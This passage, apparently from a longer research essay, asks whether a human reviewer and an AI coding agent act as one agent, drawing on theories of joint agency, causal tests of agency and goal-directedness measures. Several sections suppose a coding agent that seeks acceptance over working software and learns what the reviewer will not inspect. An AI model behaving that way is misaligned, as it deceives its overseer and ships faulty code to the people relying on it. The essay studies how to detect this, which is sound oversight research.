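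In the table, two judges accept that the change does what was asked, two that it is safe, and two that it should stay out. With equal weights and a single standard, the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent, and so is rejecting them all, which would mean holding that the change does not do what was asked, is unsafe and should go in.

Oversight usually avoids the problem by not giving every member's judgment equal weight. If the reviewer has the final say on every question, the group's view is always consistent, but only because it is the reviewer's view. List calls such a rule a dictatorship. One member can also come to control the outcome without anyone intending it. If the reviewer copies the agent's answers, the agent in effect has two votes out of three, so the majority never contradicts itself and the checker's vote never changes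 the result. Consistent decisions therefore don't prove that a group is working well.

The reviewer and the agent can produce a similar gap without the checker if they divide the work. Suppose the reviewer decides whether a change does what was asked and the agent decides whether it is safe. If the reviewer thinks the change does what was asked but is unsafe, and the agent thinks it is safe but does something else, the change passes on both points and is accepted, although each of them would have rejected it.

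Pettit takes such cases as evidence that the group has a mind of its own, because its view is rational but does not match its members' views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that if the members follow the procedure because each of them wants the group to be consistent, their individual intentions explain the result. In a software project, the intentions of whoever configured the approval rules may explain it, and that person may be neither the reviewer nor the agent. A gap between the group's view and its members' views is therefore a reason to look for a group agent, but it falls well short of proving that there is one, because a single vote does not show whether the group goes on to pursue a goal.

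### Accounts made for people and AI

Some philosophers have dropped the requirement that every party have intentions. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that a person and a machine can form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. It also argues that older theories mistakenly judge the whole by its parts when they ask whether the AI is conscious. To avoid counting every useful tool as part of a collective agent, the paper distinguishes contributions that are part of the collective's thinking from those that only assist it.

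The reviewer and the agent clearly have complementary abilities, and after a year they may interact smoothly. Alignment is the difficult part. The paper requires the AI's objectives to be deeply integrated with human values, which is more than wanting the same result on a given day, but it does not say how to achieve this. An agent trained to get its work accepted would fail this requirement whenever acceptance did not match the quality of the software. The requirement may also be too strict, because a company can act as an agent even when its members disagree about its purpose.

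Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, treats the person and the AI as separate even when they work very closely. He classifies AI agents by whether someone has given them a mandate, a revocable authorisation to act on that person's behalf. An agent with a mandate is "delegated". It becomes "symbiotic" if the mandate persists and the agent continuously follows the person's situation, estimates their condition and adapts to them. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, presents this as theory and reports no experiments.

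His example of delegated agency is a coding agent that completes a task for a developer. An agent that worked with the same reviewer for a year and learned their habits could come closer to the symbiotic form, but it would still act for the reviewer and answer to them. Learning those habits would also make it easier for the agent to predict what the reviewer will not inspect.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, examine intentions that form with an AI's help. Someone searching for a word to finish the sentence "This philosopher's writing is too…" may accept "abstruse" from a colleague and make the word their own. A language model can supply such words too. They call the result "midtention" when the AI's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

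Programmers who accept code completions as they type come close to this, but a reviewer who receives a finished change does not, because Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider exchanging complete pieces of work more like a conversation. Even in the first case, they do not treat the AI as a second agent. In their view, its output is structured like purposeful work because it learned from such work by humans, but the intention belongs to the person. They also accept that people may adopt suggestions out of trust or laziness, so feeling like the author of some code is no evidence of having checked it.

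Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, object to the idea that people can share an intention with current AI. People who act together can give each other reasons, and can rely on each other's understanding when their own is incomplete. A sailor in a storm may not know the captain's full plan but can explain hauling a rope as part of what the crew is doing. A playwright can rely on an actor in the same way, but Zhang and Varshney argue that a playwright who replaces the actor with an AI voice has nobody to defer to, because the system is not conscious and does not recognise the playwright as a partner.

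The objection rests more on assuming that AI lacks consciousness than on arguing for it, and someone who defines intentions by their role in planning could reject the requirement. If the objection is right, it rules out joint action that depends on mutual recognition. It does not affect List and Pettit's account, since the parts of a group agent need not recognise each other. It does suggest that it is useful to ask a reviewer why the code does what it does. A reviewer who can answer only "that's how the agent wrote it" has lost track of the reasons for work they approved, whether the agent is a partner or a tool.

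The table applies each account to the reviewer who judges finished changes from a coding agent.

| Account | Result for the pair | Facts on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman: interlocking intentions | Undecided | Whether the agent's plans work as intentions, and whether it gets changes accepted openly |
| Gilbert: joint commitment | Probably fails | Whether the agent can bind itself and hold the reviewer to anything |
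| Tuomela: acting as group members | Probably fails | Whether the agent acts for the team's reasons, and whether the reviewer counts it as a member |
| Pacherie: shared intention "lite" | Undecided | Whether both think of themselves as a team and reason about what is best for it |
| List and Pettit: group agency | Undecided, but open to investigation | Whether a goal of the pair explains its decisions better than either party's aims do |
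| *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* | Undecided | Whether the agent's objectives still match the reviewer's when bad work would win approval |
| Ferreira: symbiotic agency | Fails if the agent works task by task | Whether it has a standing mandate and continuously follows the reviewer's situation |
| Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo: midtention | Fails for finished changes | Whether the reviewer adopts the agent's contributions while writing the code |
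| Zhang and Varshney: mutual recognition | Fails, on their view of AI | Whether the agent is conscious and can give and respond to reasons |

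## Testing by intervention whether the pair responds as one agent

Watching ordinary work seldom reveals whether the coding agent is aiming at good software or only at getting its work accepted. An assessor can create a revealing case, rather than wait for one, by changing something about the situation and seeing who responds.

### The causal definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

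0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

A mouse that wants cheese goes right, because its probability of getting the cheese is only 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the mouse will go left once it has learned this. It would also switch if the cheese was on each side as often as before but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that went right out of habit would keep going right in both cases.

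Three variables describe a run: the mouse's choice, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. The choice is a decision variable, because it adapts to its consequences. Getting the cheese is a utility variable, because the mouse wants it for its own sake. The mouse values the square only as a means to the cheese. An experimenter can confirm this by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, since the mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

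Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which describes how its value comes about. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change in how one part of a system works that the other parts can adapt to. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, is not a mechanism intervention, so the mouse's failure to respond would not show whether it is an agent.

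Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, records which policies respond, and then cuts connections, as with the random cheese, to separate what each agent wants from what it uses as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the agents correctly under five assumptions. Two are hard to meet when the subject is human: every agent always chooses the best available policy, and the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. Another matters for overseers because it in effect requires different agents to have separate utilities.

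### A frozen model and its training

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

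They say the same of a model that has finished training. If its actions start to have different effects, the model will generally behave as before, but it would have learned to act differently if the developers had trained it under the new conditions. They therefore treat the model together with its training process as the agent.

Language models complicate this because they can respond to information in a prompt without any change to their parameters. A coding agent may test its work more thoroughly if someone tells it that nobody else will. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring both whether a system adapts and how quickly. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. Similarly, a reviewer might respond to a new policy the same morning, while a coding agent might respond only after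 its next round of training. An assessor who stops watching after a day could wrongly conclude that the agent does not respond.

If the agent adapts only through training, the assessor has to include the training process in the system being tested. If training combines the verdicts of many reviewers, the assessor may also have to change the behaviour of many of them at once.

### The actor, the critic and the human rater

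An experimenter can run the same test on the actor-critic system, in which the actor follows the critic's estimates of reward. The actor's utility is *Y*, the critic's estimate for the action the actor chooses. The critic's utility is −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward.

Suppose action A leads to a favourable state 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. A reward follows 90% of the time in the favourable state and 10% of the time otherwise. An accurate critic estimates the chance of reward as 0.74 for A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 0.26 for B, and the actor chooses A. If the experimenter swaps the rewards attached to the two states, the estimates swap too, and the actor changes to B. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing A. The actor responds to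 the reward only through the critic, and the critic takes no action, so only the two together steer towards reward.

A human reviewer has a similar position in the coding agent's reward loop. Training favours whatever the reviewer accepts, so a change in what makes software work may reach the agent only through the reviewer's verdicts. If those verdicts depend on how the software performs, the pair will steer towards working software even if the agent alone is steering towards acceptance, so a good reviewer can make the pair look more like a single goal-directed system. If the verdicts depend only on how the code looks, the pair will steer towards good-looking code.

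The comparison fails in several ways. Training keeps correcting the critic against the actual reward, whereas a reviewer may never learn which accepted changes failed. The critic is trained only to be accurate, but a reviewer also wants to finish the queue. The reviewer can also stop an action, which the critic cannot do. If the reviewer does so for reasons that the agent's reward does not reflect, treating the pair as one reward-seeking agent will give wrong predictions.

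### A recommender that adapts to how people change

A system that recommends articles or videos may gain clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme and so easier to predict. One proposed safeguard is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that a system rewarded this way would have no incentive to change users' opinions.

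Kenton and colleagues show that whether a recommender system influences its users in a goal-directed way depends on where its model of the user came from. If developers built the model from records of past users, those records already reflect how people responded to the recommendations. If people's opinions had shifted differently, the records would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as a sign of goal-directed influence. The ordinary diagram of the system looks the same either way, and the difference appears only when the mechanisms are drawn in.

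A reward model built from a reviewer's past verdicts raises the same problem. Suppose that reading compressed code makes the reviewer like it more. An assessor could test whether training exploits this by training one copy of the agent on this reviewer's verdicts and another on the verdicts of someone whose taste does not change with exposure. If the first copy learns to write compressed code before the reviewer likes it, and the second does not, the training process is responding to the way the reviewer changes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

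Such a result would show that the AI influences the reviewer, but not that the two are one agent. An AI adapting to being overruled would not show this either. Kenton and colleagues model an AI whose decisions a person may override, and find that the AI's best policy generally depends on how the person overrides them. A coding agent that plans around the reviewer's vetoes fits this model, in which the override is part of the agent's environment.

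### One utility function and two agents

The procedure goes wrong in the assistance game described earlier, where a person and a robot share a utility function. It groups decisions by the utility they respond to, and every decision in the game responds to the same one, so it assigns them all to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe the causal diagram is right and the error comes in the last step, which divides decisions among agents. They suggest that a condition about what each agent can recall might fix it, but leave this to future work.

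If an analysis merges a reviewer and a coding agent into one agent, that likewise doesn't prove that the coding agent has captured the reviewer. It may only mean that both want working software.

### Collective agency as causal abstraction

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses termites to explain how a group can have a goal that its members lack. A colony's behaviour is easy to predict from the goal of building a mound, but a single termite's is hard to predict that way. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the idea precise in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as an agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does, even if its members have no joint intention.

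Their account compares two causal models. The detailed model *M* contains every party, and the simple model *M*′ replaces several parties with one agent. Two translations connect them. The first, τ, converts the detailed variables *V* into the simple variables *V*′. For the reviewer and the coding agent, it might reduce thousands of lines of code and a page of comments to "a working change went in". The second, ω, converts an intervention *y* on the detailed mechanisms into an intervention on the simple ones. Jørgensen and colleagues' Definition 14 counts *M*′ as an abstraction of *M* if

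P(τ(*V*); *M*, *y*) = P(*V*′; *M*′, ω(*y*))

for every intervention *y* that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes. Each side gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes once everyone has adapted to the intervention and the policies are in equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must match. The equation means that an analyst can either intervene on the detailed system and simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and will get the same answer. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to something one could do to the detailed system.

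A model can satisfy the equation trivially, because anything, even a rock, maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

Their Proposition 17 applies the definition to a one-step actor-critic system with an accurate critic. It proves that a model with a single agent that wants the reward is a strong abstraction of the detailed model. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that such a model was accurate. In the numerical example, the single-agent model predicts A before the swap and B after it, as the detailed model does.

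However, the simple model leaves out the critic. It has no variable to which ω could map an intervention on the critic, so it cannot predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's estimates. Similarly, a single-agent model that leaves out the reviewer might accurately predict the effects of a new customer or a new programming language, but not what would happen if the reviewer became stricter.

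Jørgensen and colleagues also show that sharing a utility function is not enough to make two agents a single agent. Their example has the same payoffs as the two naming conventions, where both parties do best if both follow A but also gain a little if both follow B. If both already follow B, neither gains by switching alone, so two agents that each respond as well as possible to the other can stay at B. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick A. The detailed two-agent model therefore has two equilibria while the simple one-agent model has one, so the simple model is not a valid abstraction.

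If each party instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick A and the single-agent model is valid. Whether two parties with the same goal count as one agent therefore depends on how each expects the other to respond.

### When fixed parts cannot form an agent

It would be useful to be able to rule out a collective agent without testing every intervention. Proposition 16 does this for one kind of system. Suppose that *M*′ is a strong abstraction of *M*, and that one decision in *M*′ stands for several parts of *M*. That decision cannot belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

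- (i) The translation of the decision's inputs loses no information, so two different inputs in *M* never become the same input in *M*′.
- (ii) Each of the parts follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The idea is that a whole cannot adapt if none of its parts do. Condition (i) guards against careless simplification, which can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose an automated checker always passes 90% of short changes and 50% of long ones. If the simple model records only that a change arrived, the checker will seem to become stricter when developers move from short changes to long ones.

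The proposition would apply to an automated checker paired with software that rewrites code by fixed rules, so the two could not form a non-trivial agent, however smoothly they worked together. Once a reviewer responds to higher stakes or the developers retrain the AI, condition (ii) fails and the proposition no longer applies. The pair might then be an agent, but the failure of the condition does not show that it is one.

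Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help show that AI systems meant to check each other, such as two models debating in front of a judge, are not secretly working together. The present result is too weak for most such cases, because models that learn from a debate or adjust to their opponents do not have fixed rules, and a good overseer also has to adjust.

### Five countries and three voting rules

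Most groups are at best approximately one agent. To measure how good the approximation is, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is their own country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

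The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to learn ω, which translates changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's. They then tested the model on 500 new interventions, against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

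| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: payments encourage honest voting, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the country picks the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

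Under the first rule, the country behaves exactly like one agent, so the remaining error comes from estimating the model. Under the median rule there was no such guarantee, but the single-agent model still worked well. When a random citizen decided, the model did worse than the baseline because the result depended heavily on which citizen was chosen. A reviewer who inspects a random sample of changes and approves the rest without checking them may create a similar difficulty, since chance determines whether the reviewer's standards apply to a particular change.

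The figures come from a deliberately unrealistic simulation, and the baseline was easy to beat. They show that a single-agent model can be good enough to predict a group, but not that it is better than a model of the individuals, which would be exact in this simulation. It is harder to meet List's standard, that we should ascribe agency to a group when we cannot make sense of its behaviour otherwise.

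### Raising the cost of bad code

To apply this approach to the reviewer and the coding agent, an assessor would change three mechanisms one at a time: the consequences of accepting bad code, the reviewer's instructions and the agent's reward. Before each change, the assessor would write down what a single-agent model and a two-agent model each predict.

Suppose one change in five has a fault. The agent can run extra tests, at $1 per change, to find and fix 75% of the faults before it submits the work. The reviewer can catch 80% of the remaining faults by reading closely, which takes $3 of working time, but catches none by skimming. At first, each fault that gets through costs the company $4. The assessor then raises this cost to $40.

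| Precaution | Expected cost per change if a fault costs $4 | Expected cost per change if a fault costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| Extra tests | $1.20 | $3.00 |
| Close reading | $3.16 | $4.60 |
| Both | $4.04 | $4.40 |

A single agent that wanted to keep the total cost down would take no precautions at $4. At $40, it would run the extra tests and let the reviewer keep skimming. Two separate agents would respond differently, because a coding agent that seeks only acceptance has no reason to run more tests while the reviewer skims and accepts everything. If the company holds the reviewer responsible for failures, the reviewer will start to read closely instead of skimming.

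The order of events matters because the two-agent pair may later look like the single agent. A reviewer who reads closely rejects 16% of the changes. Extra tests would reduce this to 4%, so the next round of training encourages the agent to run them. Close reading then saves only $1.60 per change and still costs $3, so the reviewer goes back to skimming. The pair now behaves as the single-agent model predicted, with the agent running extra tests and the reviewer skimming.

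This may not last, because once the reviewer skims, the extra tests no longer benefit the agent. If training penalises slow work even slightly, the agent will drop them and the cycle will start again. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and do not capture such cycles. An assessor therefore needs to record who responds first and what happens after each round of training, and cannot rely on a single measurement at the end.

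There is some evidence about how people respond when the consequences change. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would accept an AI's answer without working out their own. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and thinking takes effort worth λ, the person accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ/(γ + β),

where *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that each is right. Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and the effort is worth 1. If γ + β is 5, the threshold is 70%, and the person follows the AI despite being the better judge. If γ + β is 20, the threshold rises to 85%, and the person does the work. A reviewer may therefore start checking more carefully because the stakes have risen, while wanting exactly what they wanted before.

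Holstein and colleagues tested a related change on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves when the AI had low confidence. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group. The third scheme reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the joint results, while the second led people to chase the bonus at the expense of accuracy. An assessor who simply paid a reviewer for rejecting changes might likewise learn more about the effect of the payment than about how the pair behaves.

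The AI in this experiment was a fixed image classifier, so only the people could adapt. The results help predict what a reviewer will do, but they do not test whether a person and an AI respond as one agent.

### Changing the instructions and the reward

For the second intervention, the assessor could tell the reviewer to judge only whether code is readable. For the third, the developers could retrain the coding agent to write short code, with no reward for acceptance. The table compares two possible single-agent models with a two-agent model in which the coding agent seeks reward and the reviewer weighs failures against effort.

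| Change | One agent that wants working software | One agent that wants accepted changes | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad code costs more | Whichever party can prevent faults more cheaply does so | Nothing changes | The reviewer reads more closely, and the coding agent changes only after retraining |
| The reviewer judges only readability | The coding agent looks harder for the faults that the reviewer now ignores | The coding agent writes more readable code and neglects other faults | The coding agent writes more readable code and neglects other faults, after retraining |
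| The coding agent's reward is for short code | The code stays long where it needs to be | The coding agent keeps to what the reviewer accepts, or the reviewer becomes more lenient | The coding agent shortens code even where this breaks it, and the reviewer rejects more |

No single row is enough. For example, changing the reviewer's instructions barely distinguishes a pair that wants its changes accepted from two separate agents. The pair passes the test only if one utility function predicts its responses to all three interventions better than the two-agent model does. Passing would not show whether the AI had absorbed the overseer, because a pair that wanted working software could pass as well as one that wanted its changes accepted, and only in the second would the overseer be failing as a check on the AI.

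Changing the reward also helps to distinguish the agent's goals from its means, as handing out cheese at random did for the mouse. If the retrained agent stops adjusting its work to this reviewer's habits, getting its work accepted was only a means to reward. Training is supposed to make the agent follow its new reward, so it is more informative to check whether the reviewer's standards change too.

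Someone who thinks the pair is one agent could object that changing the coding agent's reward changes the pair's goal, just as changing citizens' preferences changes their country's goal. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition allows this, because it places almost no restrictions on ω. They think any further restrictions should depend on context. But if the assessor can choose the translation after seeing the results, almost any response will fit.

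*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be for causal abstraction, which explains a neural network by finding a translation between its internal activity and the steps of a simple algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. In one experiment, language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, were perfectly matched to an algorithm for a language task.

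Their proof concerns neural networks and does not carry over directly to people and coding agents, but the precaution still applies. The assessor should fix the utility function and the translation after seeing the responses to some changes, then use them to predict the responses to others, as Jørgensen and colleagues did with their 500 new interventions. This requires at least three changes, and several versions of each would be better.

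### What is impractical with real people

Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many repetitions. Even a rough measurement takes many. Suppose the assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of bad changes that the reviewer accepts, at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about 80 bad changes before the intervention and 80 after it. An initial period and three interventions would therefore require 320 bad changes, or 1,600 changes in all if one in five is bad. The assessor must also know which changes are bad. A reviewer who handled 20 changes a day would need 80 working days, and might become more tired or more skilled in that time for reasons unrelated to the interventions.

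A frozen coding agent can start every trial from the same state, but a human reviewer remembers the previous trial. The assessor could use different reviewers for different conditions, as Holstein and colleagues did. The results would then describe reviewers on average, rather than the one reviewer in question, who had spent a year with one agent.

An assessor also cannot impose just any rule on a person. A reviewer told to judge only readability may still reject obviously dangerous code, and should. Telling a reviewer that failures now have worse consequences also reminds them that someone cares about their work, and that reminder alone could make them more careful. A comparison group could receive a similar reminder with no change in the consequences. Releasing faulty code to real customers to make the consequences genuine would be irresponsible, so the experiment would have to use a test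 environment or change the reviewer's pay.

The agent's side is easier to change, but mostly for its developers. A company that only uses a coding agent usually cannot alter the agent's reward.

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Jørgensen and colleagues tested a human overseer. The first paper uses diagrams of hypothetical systems, and the second uses proofs and simulated voters. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, so there is no confirmed case to calibrate the test against.

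In a smaller, feasible experiment, developers could freeze one copy of the agent and vary the reviewers' instructions and incentives. Separately, they could train several copies on the same recorded verdicts with different rewards, and have reviewers judge the outputs without knowing which copy wrote them. This would show how each party responds to changes in the other, but it would miss any behaviour that emerges only when both adapt to each other over months, as they do in the reward loop.

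## Measuring which goal the pair's decisions serve

Each single-agent model in those tests assumes a goal, such as working software or accepted changes. Before comparing the models, an assessor needs a way to measure how well a goal predicts what the pair does. Such a measure can show which proposed goal best fits a record of verdicts, but not that the reviewer and the coding agent are one agent, because the same calculation works for a reviewer with no AI.

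### The intentional stance

The measures build on Daniel Dennett's view that something is an agent if treating it as one helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguishes three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

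*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to show when a system is better described by a goal than by its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well contains a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is a far easier description than the list.

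Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to choose between two stances towards a system, treating it as a "device" or as an "agent". A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, while an agent usually takes the best action for some goal. They gave the two hypotheses even odds at the start and updated them as a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent hypothesis made its moves about 900 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path better than a goal of avoiding them, though an observer might have attributed that goal to it.

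If a rule such as "accept whenever the tests pass" predicts the reviewer's verdicts better than any goal does, the assessor has little reason to attribute a goal to the pair.

### Comparing a goal with random choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with random choice instead of with a rule. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it picks every option equally often.

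A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so the measure needs a prediction for each level of success. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in further assumptions. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) In a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β × expected utility). The number β describes how reliably the system picks the better option. The score is

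MEG(π) = max Eπ[Σ (ln π′(*D* | *I*) − ln(1/*n*))].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *D* is a decision, *I* is the information available when the system makes it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and Eπ averages over what the system actually does. The maximum is over the policies π′ just described, so the score uses whichever level of success best fits the system's decisions.

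Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the mouse four times as likely to approach the cheese as to move away. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

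The lowest score is zero, for random choice. The highest is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options in each, for a system that always takes the uniquely best option. For one choice between two options, this is ln 2, or 0.69. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so an assessor should compare scores per decision. Doubling every utility does not change the score.

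A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If the company released every change whatever the reviewer decided, even careful verdicts would score zero for keeping bad code out of the product. Success at an easy goal also counts for less. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area a simulated agent had to reach, the agent's score fell because more policies would have got there by luck.

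### Scoring the reviewer's verdicts

To apply the measure to the reviewer and the coding agent, suppose an assessor assembles a test set of changes, half good and half bad. The agent presents each change with its usual summary and test results, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. The reviewer's verdict counts as the pair's decision in the calculation.

At first the reviewer accepts 95% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. The verdict is correct (95% + 80%)/2 = 87.5% of the time, and the acceptance rate is (95% + 20%)/2 = 57.5%. If a share *q* of the verdicts serve a goal, and the goal gives equal weight to every verdict, the score is

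ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

For the goal "correct verdict", this is

0.693 + 0.875 ln 0.875 + 0.125 ln 0.125 = 0.693 − 0.117 − 0.260 ≈ 0.32.

For the goal "acceptance", it is

0.693 + 0.575 ln 0.575 + 0.425 ln 0.425 = 0.693 − 0.318 − 0.364 ≈ 0.01.

A year later the reviewer accepts 80% of the bad changes. The verdict is now correct 57.5% of the time and the acceptance rate is 87.5%, so the two scores have swapped.

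| | Correct verdicts | Score for "correct verdict" | Acceptance rate | Score for "acceptance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 87.5% | 0.32 | 57.5% | 0.01 |
| A year later | 57.5% | 0.01 | 87.5% | 0.32 |

Even small scores add up to strong evidence over many verdicts. A typical record of 20 verdicts at the start is about 560 times as probable if we assume that the pair aims for correct verdicts as it is if we assume coin-tossing (*e*^(20 × 0.316)). If we assume that the pair aims for acceptance, the record is only about 1.25 times as probable as under coin-tossing.

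### Seeking acceptance or accepting from habit

The later score of 0.32 for acceptance does not prove that anyone wants acceptance, because a reviewer who clicks "accept" from habit could produce the same verdicts as a pair that works to get changes accepted.

Psychologists test whether an action is goal-directed or habitual by making its outcome worthless, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that people stop an action they perform for its outcome once the outcome loses its value, but continue one that a cue triggers from habit. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food that the experimenters later devalued. Rats with moderate training then pressed less, but those with extensive training kept pressing. A reviewer who has spent a year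 accepting changes has also had extensive practice, so they may well be accepting them out of habit.

The assessor could tell the reviewer and the agent that accepted changes will no longer count towards anyone's targets or the agent's reward. A pair that was seeking acceptance should then stop favouring it, while a reviewer acting from habit should keep accepting changes. But a reviewer with nothing to gain may also keep accepting them, because clicking "accept" is easy. The result is clearer if accepting now takes a little extra effort, such as a few more minutes of work.

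This is a mechanism intervention, and the agent may need retraining before it responds. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes two versions for AI agents. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is worthless. But according to the paper, an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone is little evidence of which one it uses.

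The reviewer's habit may harm the company as much as a goal pursued by the pair would, since either lets in four-fifths of the bad changes. But the habit is no reason to analyse the pair as a single goal-directed system, even if the reviewer has stopped being a useful check.

### How the assessor's choices affect the score

MEG gives the same score for pursuing a goal as for avoiding it. A reviewer who gave the wrong verdict 87.5% of the time would score 0.32 for "correct verdict", the same as one who gave the right verdict 87.5% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this can be fixed by making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

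Choosing which goals to propose is harder. A low score may mean only that the assessor did not think of the right goal. If the pair's real aim were to finish by five o'clock, neither score in the table would show it.

MacDermott and colleagues also provide a version that searches a class of goals for the best fit, but a class that is too flexible will fit any behaviour. Suppose the assessor allows any goal that depends on both the verdict and the quality of the change. The best fit is then 0.34 both at the start and a year later. At first, the fitted goal rewards accepting good changes and rejecting bad ones. Later, it rewards accepting both, and accepting a bad change is worth a little under half as much as accepting a good one. The score stays the same although the reviewer has become far less useful, so measuring only how goal-directed the pair is would miss the decline that matters. This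 class of goals would also fit any pair of acceptance rates perfectly.

"Acceptance" is a questionable goal for a related reason. It is the decision itself, and any system that always makes the same decision gets the maximum score for it. A faulty program that approved every change would score 0.69 for acceptance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest excluding a system's own actions from the goals. Here, that would mean scoring a consequence of the decision, such as whether working code reaches the product.

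They also prove a result that can save the assessor from waiting for distant consequences. If the verdicts affect customers only through the code that reaches the product, a pair that scores well for some goal about customers must score at least as well for some goal about that code.

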